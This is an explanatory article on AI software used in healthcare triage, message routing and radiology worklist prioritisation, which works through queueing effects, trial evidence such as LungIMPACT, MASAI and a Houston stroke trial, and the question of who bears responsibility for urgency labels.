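# AI in triage, message routing and urgency labelling: when it shapes patient outcomes without a diagnosis, and who is responsible

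## How patients are sorted before anyone diagnoses them

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, usually before any diagnosis. Hospitals and clinics do it because more patients arrive than staff can see at once. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Staff face the same problem with messages in a clinic's inbox, calls to a telephone advice line, and scans waiting for a specialist in a radiology department.

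Nurses, receptionists and doctors have long sorted patients by hand, and software now does some of this work. A program can set a patient's urgency level, move a scan up a list, choose which inbox receives a message, or tell a person at home that care can wait. These actions can change when a patient is treated and by whom, even if the program never names a disease. An urgency label is any mark, score or category that indicates how quickly staff or a patient should act, whether a nurse or a program produced it.

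### One patient, four queues

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman wakes with tightness across her chest. The cause could be a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, a strained muscle or anxiety, and nobody will know which for several hours.

She starts by messaging her clinic through its patient portal, where her message arrives among prescription refills and billing queries. A medical assistant opens it and chooses whether to send it to the nurse on duty, her own doctor (who may answer at the end of the day) or the front desk, which books appointments. Routing is this choice of which person, team, service or programme receives a patient, message or referral. The choice of inbox determines how urgently the clinic treats the message, even though the assistant has not marked it urgent or non-urgent. If it sits with the front desk until the afternoon, the clinic has in effect treated chest tightness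 as something that can wait that long.

Suppose the duty nurse gets the patient's message and asks her to ring the advice line. Another nurse there asks a set of questions (when did the discomfort start, does it spread to the arm, is she short of breath) and then tells her to call an ambulance, go to an emergency department now, see a doctor this week, or rest at home and watch for changes. Advice to rest at home is reassurance, meaning an output that tells a patient, directly or by implication, that care is not needed or can wait. An offer of an appointment next Thursday can also be reassurance, because it implies that care can wait. If the advice to stay at home is wrong, the mistake is hard to catch because the patient has left the queue and no member of staff will walk past and notice that she looks worse.

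The nurse sends her to the emergency department. A triage nurse there gives her an acuity level, which is an urgency category on a fixed scale. In the United States the scale is nearly always the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the index, puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. The nurse works through four decision points in order:

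- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube or defibrillation? If so, she is level 1.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or is she in severe pain or distress? If so, she is level 2.
- **C.** How many types of resource will she need before she can leave the department? None makes her level 5, one makes her level 4, and two or more make her level 3. Blood tests count as one type however many the doctor orders, and a chest X-ray is another. Tablets and crutches do not count.
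- **D.** Are her vital signs worrying? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

The handbook lists chest pain that might come from the heart, in a patient who does not need resuscitation, as an example of level 2. But a nurse who attributes the tightness to anxiety will move past point B, count a blood test and an X-ray at point C, and assign level 3. The woman then joins the largest group in the waiting room, whereas at level 2 the nurse would normally alert the treatment area at once.

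An ESI level determines the order in which patients are seen but doesn't set a maximum wait, unlike categories in the Australian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales. A level 3 patient can wait twenty minutes on a quiet morning or most of a night in winter. Crowding also affects the level itself, and disputes over who controls it predate AI triage software. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients when beds are short, and calls the practice dangerous because the level should reflect the patient's risk, not the state of the department.

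An emergency doctor eventually sees her and orders a CT pulmonary angiogram, a scan of the lung arteries that can show a clot. The finished scan joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick the next scan to read. Its place in the queue depends on when it arrived and how urgent the doctor marked it. The radiologist who opens it may be the first person all day able to diagnose her.

### When the label is wrong

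Undertriage means giving a patient a lower urgency than the case needs, so the patient waits too long. Overtriage is the opposite error, and it takes up a bed or a doctor's attention that somebody sicker could have used.

Estimates of how often nurses undertriage or overtriage patients depend heavily on who measures it and how. The handbook cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct ESI level 59% of the time. The largest count, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. It compared the levels nurses assigned with the care patients went on to receive. By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than white patients, after adjustment for other characteristics.

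The method relies on hindsight, so a patient who looked stable at the desk and collapsed two hours later can count as undertriaged, even though no nurse could have known. The researchers did not measure whether mislabelled patients fared worse, and their data predate the current version of the index. Still, the study is the best available description of triage without software, and any program should be compared with it rather than with error-free triage.

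Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that get an urgent label, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that do not get one. Sax and colleagues found that ESI levels 1 and 2 identified patients who turned out to need critical interventions with a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4%. The table applies those rates to an imaginary department with 1,000 visits and rounds the results to whole patients. Thirty of the patients are critically ill, roughly the proportion that the study's figures imply.

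| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 20 | 161 | 181 |
| Level 3, 4 or 5 | 10 | 809 | 819 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 20 out of 30, and specificity is 809 out of 970. The 10 patients in the lower left cell were dangerously undertriaged. They make up 1% of all visits but a third of the critically ill patients, so published error rates for triage tools can look reassuring or alarming depending on which denominator the writer chose.

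Many of the 161 belonged in level 2, because a nurse has to act on risk, and it was reasonable to hurry a patient with chest pain even if it turned out to be harmless. Sax and colleagues counted a level 2 patient as overtriaged only if the patient used fewer than two types of resource.

Software that scores patients has a cut-off, the score at which its label changes. Lowering the cut-off moves some of the 10 into the top row, along with some of the 809, and raising it moves patients out of that row. A better model can reduce both missed patients and false alarms, but for any given model somebody has to choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient.

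### Four kinds of software

Each queue in the woman's day now has software that can do part of the sorting. Four tools serve as examples.

A patient message router uses the text of a portal message, and sometimes parts of the medical record, to assign a category, an urgency label or a destination inbox. Staff see the sorted inbox, but the patient and any nurse who didn't receive the message do not.

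A consumer symptom chatbot takes in whatever a person types about how she feels, and some now take in other data too. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* that users of ChatGPT Health can connect wellness apps, wearable devices and electronic medical records. The chatbot gives advice in ordinary prose, which normally only the patient sees. With the other tools, a member of staff can override the label by replacing it with another. With a chatbot, only the patient can disagree with the advice, and she asked because she did not know the answer herself.

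An emergency department acuity recommender works alongside the triage nurse. KATE, a product of the company Mednition, is one example. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* describes how it works at a Massachusetts health system: the nurse enters the usual triage data, an algorithm analyses them together with the patient's medical history, and the nurse gets an alert if a different ESI level may fit better. So if our patient's record showed an old clot in the leg, the alert might move her from level 3 to level 2. (A Mednition employee was among the four contributors to the ESI handbook, so the scale and the software are not entirely separate worlds.)

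Software that flags urgent cases on an imaging worklist analyses the scan itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a category for such products. Its *Product Classification* describes software that analyses images to pick out time-sensitive cases for specified clinicians to review. RegDataLab's *QAS — Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software Class II* gives the rest of the definition, which limits the software's output to the triage and the notification. The radiologist learns that a scan may be urgent but gets no measurement or marked-up image with the flag. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review of the field, lists uses including head CT, chest X-rays, stroke imaging and the lung-artery scan that our patient had.

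### How widely hospitals and patients use them

AI adoption in general is rising fast. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a market-research survey of 120 US health systems, in which 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier. Figures for the four tools are less complete, and most surveys use categories too broad to show them separately.

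AI adoption is furthest along in imaging. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 non-profit US health systems in autumn 2024 and found that 90% had deployed imaging AI in at least limited areas. However, that figure covers every use of AI on images, and the systems surveyed were larger than average. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *AI Landscape Analysis Weighted Topline* (2025) reports older data on worklist flags specifically. In 2022, 64% of hospitals had no FDA-cleared imaging AI in use, and 44% of those that had or planned it were using it to prioritise worklists. Only 15.8% of the hospitals approached took part (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Methodology*, 2025). In Philips' *The state of AI in diagnostic imaging* (2026), 27% of radiology managers named workflow prioritisation as a current benefit of AI. This suggests that the tool is common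 but still some way from universal, though the figure calls for some caution because Philips sells imaging systems.

Poon and colleagues found "in-basket automation" at 51% of health systems, most of which used it only in limited areas. The term covers more than message routing, so the share that automates routing is probably smaller.

It is less clear how widely AI is used in emergency triage. In the same survey, one system (2%) had deployed "AI-enabled triage", while half were developing or piloting it. The researchers listed it under patient access and marketing, next to appointment scheduling, so some respondents may not have had emergency departments in mind. UMass Memorial Health, however, started using KATE in February 2023 and later extended it to five more emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Among 658 US emergency physicians surveyed in *Early Insights Among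 Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, 22% used some form of AI decision support, but the respondents were volunteers and made up 2% of their professional college. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies published up to April 2026 and describe the tools' real-world role in nurses' work and their effect on patients as poorly defined.

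The chatbot is by far the most widely used of these tools. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and one in four of its 800 million regular users does so in a given week. Many of those questions concern bills and insurance. But Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that some people use it to diagnose themselves or manage their care when they cannot easily reach a doctor. Being told "this can wait" matters most for them. Nobody has published how many of the 40 million get that answer.

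### Influence and responsibility

An output of this kind has material influence when it is enough to change the outcome of a decision about a patient, though laws define the term differently. Its effect depends on the queue and staffing as well as the software. If three scans are waiting and a radiologist is at the desk, a flag on the patient's scan brings her result forward by minutes. If forty scans are waiting at three in the morning, the same flag could bring it forward by hours, and the lack of one could delay it by as much.

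The other question is who should have authority over the label, and who should answer for it when it does harm. Suppose the acuity recommender raises no alert, the nurse assigns level 3, and the woman waits four hours with a clot in her lung. The nurse made the final choice. The hospital, as deployer, decided to use the software on its patients and may have adjusted the cut-off. The developer built the model and knew, or should have known, which patients it tends to miss. If she had instead asked a chatbot at home and gone back to bed on its advice, only she and the company behind it would have been involved, with no nurse or hospital.

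## Changing the order in which scans are read

When the woman with chest tightness leaves the CT scanner, her images go to the hospital's archive and a copy goes automatically to the triage software. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department where every relevant head CT goes automatically to a program that detects bleeding in the brain. Triage software usually checks the type of scan and the body part first, because each product is built for particular images. It then calculates a score for how likely the scan is to show one condition, and flags the scan if the score is above the cut-off.

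Hospitals differ in what happens after software flags a scan. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes how Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, connected a haemorrhage detector to its live worklist for three months. A flag changed a scan's priority from "routine" to "stat", meaning immediate. Other products leave the worklist unchanged and put a notification on the radiologist's screen. Stroke software often sends an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team. The analysis takes a few minutes, so a flag is of little benefit to a patient whose scan a radiologist would have opened straight away.

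An unflagged scan keeps its place in the list at first. But each flagged scan that arrives later goes in front of it.

### Why one patient's flag lengthens another's wait

We can calculate the size of this effect using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Reading times average 1/μ minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few long ones. The load, ρ, is the fraction of time the radiologist spends reading.

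When a new scan arrives, there is a probability ρ that the radiologist is already reading another one. If reading times are exponential, that scan will take another 1/μ minutes on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. The average delay from the scan being read is therefore R = ρ/μ. In first-come order, the new scan also waits for the scans queued ahead of it, so its average total wait is R/(1−ρ).

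Now suppose flagged scans go first, and call the load that they create on their own ρ₁. A flagged scan waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in hand and then for any flagged scans already in the queue. If the average flagged wait is W₁, the flagged scans in the queue represent ρ₁W₁ minutes of reading. So W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives:

**Flagged wait: W₁ = R/(1−ρ₁)**

An unflagged scan has a longer list of things to wait for. It waits for the scan in hand (R), the flagged scans already there (ρ₁W₁), the unflagged scans ahead of it, and the flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. If its average wait is W₂, the unflagged scans ahead take (ρ−ρ₁)W₂ minutes and the overtaking scans take ρ₁W₂. Adding these up and solving for W₂ gives:

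**Unflagged wait: W₂ = R/((1−ρ₁)(1−ρ))**

In a department with 10-minute reads and a load of 0.9, where the software flags 20% of scans, R is 9 minutes and ρ₁ is 0.18. Scans read in first-come order wait 90 minutes on average. If flagged scans are read first, they wait about 11 minutes on average, and unflagged scans wait about 110.

The average wait across all scans is still 90 minutes, because the radiologist reads no faster than before. Out of every 100 patients, 20 have their scans read 79 minutes sooner, which makes each of the other 80 wait 20 minutes longer.

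Suppose 10 of those 100 scans are urgent and the software has a sensitivity of 90%. It flags nine of them, plus 11 scans that are not urgent. Urgent scans now wait about 21 minutes on average instead of 90. But the urgent patient whose scan was not flagged waits 110 minutes, longer than she would have without the software. Our patient would have that longer wait if her clot were small and the software missed it.

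The gain depends heavily on how busy the department is. The table repeats the calculation at a load of 0.5, with everything else the same.

| Average wait in minutes | Load 0.5 | Load 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any scan, first-come order | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Flagged scan | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Unflagged scan | 11.1 | 109.8 |
| Urgent scan, flagged or missed | 6.1 | 20.9 |
| Extra wait for a missed urgent scan | 1.1 | 19.8 |

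At the lower load the software saves an urgent patient about four minutes, and a missed patient loses about one.

With a lower cut-off, the software misses fewer urgent scans, but those it misses wait longer. Suppose the hospital with the load of 0.9 lowers its cut-off until the software flags half of all scans and catches 98% of the urgent ones. The average urgent wait falls only slightly, from 21 minutes to 19, because flagged scans now queue behind one another. An urgent scan that the software still misses waits about 164 minutes, compared with 90 with no software.

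### What the FDA researchers' models add

Researchers at the FDA have published more detailed versions of this calculation. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, went through the clearance summaries of 82 triage devices and found an average sensitivity of 95% and an average specificity of 89%. They then modelled a device with that accuracy in a department with one radiologist, 10-minute reads, a load of 0.8 and the target disease in 10% of scans. Radiologists reached diseased scans about 36 minutes sooner on average. (The paper's text also gives a figure of about an hour for this load, but that cannot be right, since a scan in first-come order would wait only 40 minutes.)

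Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist drops the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. If the radiologist finishes it first, as the formulas above assume, the saving for the same department is about 29 minutes. In the busier department of the worked example, interruptions would cut the wait for flagged scans from 11 minutes to about 2 and raise the wait for unflagged scans from 110 to about 112. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish what they are reading, so their figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. A second radiologist also reduces the benefit, because the queue is shorter to begin with.

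The model covers a single disease, and everyone without that disease counts as non-diseased. Real worklists contain patients with many urgent conditions, and most triage products detect only one. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the work to these patients. One of their scenarios has three kinds of stroke patient in the same queue:

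- patients with a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a major artery of the brain, which one program detects
- patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering, which another program detects
- patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain, for which the department has no program.

Patients with the first two conditions waited less, and patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer. Using the formulas above with the researchers' figures for prevalence and accuracy, 30-minute reads and a load of 0.8, a patient with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waits roughly 140 minutes, compared with 120 in first-come order. The software has made no mistake, because it was never meant to detect this condition. The sensitivity of the two programs would not show the delay either, since it is measured only on the diseases they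 target.

In the same model, subarachnoid patients did better when the subdural program was less specific, because it flagged more of them by accident.

A hospital with several programs can put all flagged scans in one group and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank the diseases and read the most time-sensitive first. Mastrianni and colleagues found that, compared with using one group, ranking shortened the wait for the top-ranked disease and lengthened it for the other flagged diseases. It made almost no difference to patients whose disease had no program, since their scans were read last either way.

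These results come from models. Thompson and colleagues had not confirmed that reading times are exponentially distributed. Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical data to check their multi-disease results, although an earlier validation with real data supports the single-disease version. They also knew of no previous work that had quantified how long patients wait when the software moves them down the list. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because hospitals have used such devices since 2018.

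Changing the reading order can also shorten the average wait for urgent scans while making the longest waits longer. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* simulated a worklist with eight kinds of abnormal finding. The average time to a report for a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) fell from 80 minutes to 36, while the average for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114. But the longest time for a pneumothorax rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the software classed some of them as normal and moved them down the list. The study also simulated a worklist with a maximum waiting time. This limits how long other patients can be moved ahead of one the software has missed, and a hospital can apply it without changing the software.

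### Brain haemorrhage and stroke

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment of worklist software in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. Detection can only be eight hours faster if scans were already waiting that long, so this result is a poor guide to the benefit in an emergency department that reads head CTs within the hour.

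In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) studied 8,723 head scans at the University of Chicago. The software flagged 1,829 of them (21%). For emergency patients, he found no significant difference in how soon a radiologist opened flagged and unflagged scans. The shorter delay the paper reports must therefore come from inpatients and outpatients. This fits the queueing model, because emergency scans probably had few other scans ahead of them.

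Comparing flagged scans with unflagged ones, as Arbabshirani and colleagues also did, has the further problem of overstating the benefit, because the software speeds up one group by slowing down the other. In the worked example, the gap between the groups is 99 minutes, but flagged patients gained only 79 minutes compared with first-come order. The remaining 20 minutes are the added delay for unflagged patients, which this method counts as a benefit of the software.

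Other studies don't measure how long patients wait. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a gap of about 59 minutes between the software's interpretation of a scan and the radiologist's, but patients get treatment sooner only if somebody acts on the software's result. It also reports that diagnostic performance dipped during night shifts, when a department with few radiologists would rely on flags the most.

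Before-and-after figures can also mislead. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites work by Davis and colleagues in which the time to a report fell from 67 to 59 minutes and the length of stay fell from 471 to 425 minutes. Getting a report 8 minutes sooner seems unlikely to shorten a stay by 46 minutes, so something else had probably changed as well.

The evidence is better for stroke. In a large vessel occlusion, brain tissue dies until doctors reopen the artery, often by thrombectomy, in which they pass a device through a blood vessel to remove the clot. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that for every 15 minutes earlier that treatment starts, 3.9% of patients end up with less disability. They use it to estimate how much patients benefit when scans are read sooner, but this assumes that treatment starts a minute earlier for every minute saved at the worklist.

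Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested how much the software shortens the time to treatment. Four stroke centres around Houston switched it on one after another between January 2021 and February 2022, in random order except that the main academic hospital went last. The software analysed each scan in under five minutes on average and sent an alert to the team's phones, where staff could view the images and message one another. The trial covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before their hospital switched on the software and 103 after.

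After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from hospital arrival to the start of thrombectomy was 11.2 minutes shorter. The result barely changed when the researchers allowed for gradual improvement over the trial period. This is good evidence that the package of alert, image viewer and group messaging speeds up treatment, though the trial can't separate the effect of the alert from that of better team communication.

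The evidence on outcomes is much weaker. Neither the share of patients who were functionally independent nor the length of stay differed between the groups. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but that comparison was unadjusted, and patients in the later group had slightly less damage on their first scan. Eleven minutes is also too little to explain such a fall, according to the estimate Thompson and colleagues cite. If the software had saved that many lives, the share of patients who were independent would probably have risen too. With 243 patients, the trial was too small to establish whether the software improved outcomes.

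Other studies have not settled the question either. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, also report a shorter time to treatment, in 222 patients at one centre. But they compared the years before and after installation, so other improvements may have contributed, and one researcher worked for the vendor. Sheth (2023), in *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate*, reports a cluster-randomised trial in which alerts did not significantly change how many patients with these strokes had a thrombectomy. The alerts seem to bring treatment forward for patients who would have had it anyway.

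### Chest X-rays and the queue after the queue

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear negative result from LungIMPACT, the largest trial of worklist prioritisation. The trial analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. The researchers randomised by day whether the software sent abnormal films to the reporting staff for immediate attention. On all days, staff could see the software's findings on every film, so the trial isolated the effect of changing the reading order.

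| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in time to the report was statistically significant. The stage of cancer at diagnosis didn't differ. The overall time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, so the 14-day figure is more useful.

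The software worked as intended, and reports came out 13 hours sooner, but that is about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis. After the report, patients still had to wait for a CT scan and a clinic appointment, and the flag did not shorten those waits. Woznitza and colleagues put the current median wait for a chest CT in England at 15 days, although the national pathway calls for one within 72 hours of an abnormal X-ray. Only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day CT, split almost equally between the two groups.

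An earlier trial by some of the same researchers suggests that patients are diagnosed sooner when a trial also changes what happens to them after the report, and not only when the report is written, as in LungIMPACT. In Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, radiographers reported the X-ray at once and could send the patient for a CT that day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial included only 49 cancers, compared with 558 in LungIMPACT.

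One could object that LungIMPACT should have required staff to review flagged films before patients went home. Woznitza and colleagues reply that this would have tested a new pathway rather than the software. They advise against worklist prioritisation in this setting, and suggest that hospitals that want faster diagnosis follow each confirmed flag with a set of further tests. Their result applies to one product and to outpatients with a possible cancer. It does not rule out a benefit in conditions such as stroke, where a delay of minutes can affect the outcome and a team is ready to act.

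In the trial, 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray on which the software found nothing abnormal. On a prioritisation day, those X-rays would have waited behind the flagged ones.

Hospitals can change how many patients are in that position by choosing which findings to prioritise, as well as by setting the cut-off. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a chest X-ray program in silent mode, on live cases but without showing staff its output. The program can detect 124 kinds of abnormality. The researchers compared how common each one was in patients with lung cancer and in ordinary referrals, and clinicians then reviewed the list. The chosen settings had a sensitivity of 95.9% and an estimated specificity of 79.1%, so about one in five patients without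 cancer would go to the front. These settings may well be sensible, but LungIMPACT suggests they will do little for patients who still have to wait two weeks for a CT appointment.

### One reader or two

Software can also change how much attention a scan gets. Breast screening programmes in Sweden normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, a risk score from the software determined whether one radiologist or two read the images. A woman with a low score therefore went without the usual second reading, whatever her place in the queue.

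This carries a different risk from delay. A radiologist will still get to a scan that is low on a worklist, but if a lone reader misses a tumour, nobody may look again until the next screening round. The relevant measure is the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

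The trial randomised 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or roughly 82 women against 93 (HealthDay, 2026). Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, cites earlier analyses of the trial that found 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected with AI support. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms.

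Kohli also writes that AI support reduced later cancer diagnoses by 12%, which is the difference between 1.76 and 1.55. But the trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it did. A difference of about 11 women out of more than 100,000 could easily be chance, so the result supports the claim that AI-supported screening is no worse, but leaves open whether it is better. ecancer reports that women screened with AI support were also less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years. This is encouraging, but the trial has not shown that fewer of them die.

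MASAI also does not show that the risk score alone is safe. The software marked suspicious areas on the mammogram as well, and these marks may have helped a single radiologist find tumours that would otherwise have needed a second radiologist to find. A clinic that used the score to remove the second reader but switched off the marks would be using a system the trial did not test.

The interval cancer rate in MASAI includes the women with low scores, so it would have risen if losing the second reader had harmed many of them. This is an advantage over the stroke trial, in which Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues followed only patients who went on to have a thrombectomy, not the other patients whose scans were waiting at the time.

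## Assigning urgency levels in emergency care

A nurse at the triage desk chose an urgency level for the woman with chest tightness hours before her scan. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists what depends on that choice: when staff see a patient, what type of room the patient needs, and whether a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant treats them. An acuity recommender suggests the level, so it can influence all of these before anyone has examined the patient.

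### From vital signs to a level

TriageGO, one of the better-studied recommenders, came out of Johns Hopkins University. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that hospitals in Maryland, Florida and Connecticut used it and that the diagnostics business Beckman Coulter bought the company behind it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how TriageGO works.

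From the data that the nurse enters, the software takes the patient's age and sex, how she arrived, five vital signs, her main complaint and her active medical problems. Algorithms fitted to each hospital then estimate the probability of three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department's care
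- admission to hospital for any reason.

The software converts these probabilities into a recommended level from 1 to 5. If the risk of needing critical care or surgery reaches a cut-off, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose level 3, 4 or 5. In this example, the invented cut-offs are 5% for critical care and 15% for admission to reach level 3. With a 3% risk of critical care and a 12% chance of admission, our patient gets level 4. If an old clot in her record raises her risk of critical care to 6%, she gets level 2.

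This rule differs from the ESI's, which separates the lower levels by counting the resources a patient is expected to need. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray is level 3 under the ESI, but the software can put her at level 4 because she will probably go home. Severe pain can justify level 2 under the ESI, but the software's listed inputs do not include a pain score, and pain relief is not one of the outcomes it predicts.

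Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language. It is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average patient has a 30% chance of admission. Adding only the woman's heart rate raises the estimate to 36%, adding only her age raises it to 40%, and adding both raises it to 52%. Heart rate contributes 6 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. Age's value is 13, and the two values add up to the full 22-point increase.

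Hong and colleagues found that clinicians preferred plain-language summaries like these to technical charts. But a Shapley value only shows how much an input contributed to the model's output, so it cannot account for something the model never received, such as the patient's grey, sweating face. The nurse can accept the recommendation or assign another level.

Levin and colleagues report that staff usually see high-acuity patients immediately. Low-acuity patients often go to a fast track or to chairs, where clinicians treat them quickly, and level 3 patients tend to wait longest. A move from level 3 to level 4 can therefore shorten a patient's wait, but if our patient has a clot, it risks giving her only a brief visit in an area meant for minor problems. Many departments also use the level to decide how often a nurse rechecks people in the waiting room, so a wrong level can delay the recheck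 that would correct it.

### Three departments before and after TriageGO

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the main study of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It covers three emergency departments in one health system. The departments switched the software on at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each switch with the 180 days after. The table uses Levin and colleagues' figures, with those for levels 1 and 2 calculated by subtraction.

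| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The share of critical-care patients who received a high acuity level reportedly rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. If that is right, it is the most important result, because nurses would have identified more of the sickest patients even though the total number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed. About one in six critical-care patients would still have received too low a level.

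After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the software. But a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes of the shorter stays. This one compared two halves of a year, so the seasons differed, and the study period began in the middle of a pandemic.

The growth in visits makes the software's effect hard to isolate. Levin and colleagues write that the efficiency gains created capacity for 9.6% more visits, but in a full department, stays that are 5% shorter make room for only about 5% more patients. About 2% of patients left early in both periods, so more people must have arrived. If all of the extra arrivals had minor problems, they would account for over half of the rise in levels 4 and 5. They can't explain why the number of level 3 patients fell by more than 4,000, so the software probably did change how nurses labelled people.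 How much it sped up care is less certain. A stronger study would have introduced the software in the departments in random order, much as the Houston stroke trial did.

Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter, funded that analysis. Levin and Hinson work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties from the technology. Hinson also co-wrote the 2025 study, and Taylor, its first author, reports research funding from Beckman Coulter. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to want a trial by researchers with no stake in the product.

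### The Istanbul trial

Independent evidence is scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies published between 2020 and 2025, and the smallest had 146 patients.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) seems to fill the gap. Boğa reports randomising 18,000 adults at a state hospital in Istanbul, 6,000 to each of three triage methods. One was Infermedica, a program that recommends an urgency category from age, sex and one to three symptoms, sometimes with medical history and vital signs. The others were the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, in which nurses follow a flowchart for each complaint.

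| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

In the paper, the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and 39% lower than with the ESI. The paper has too many problems to support these effects, which would be remarkable for a change in how patients are sorted.

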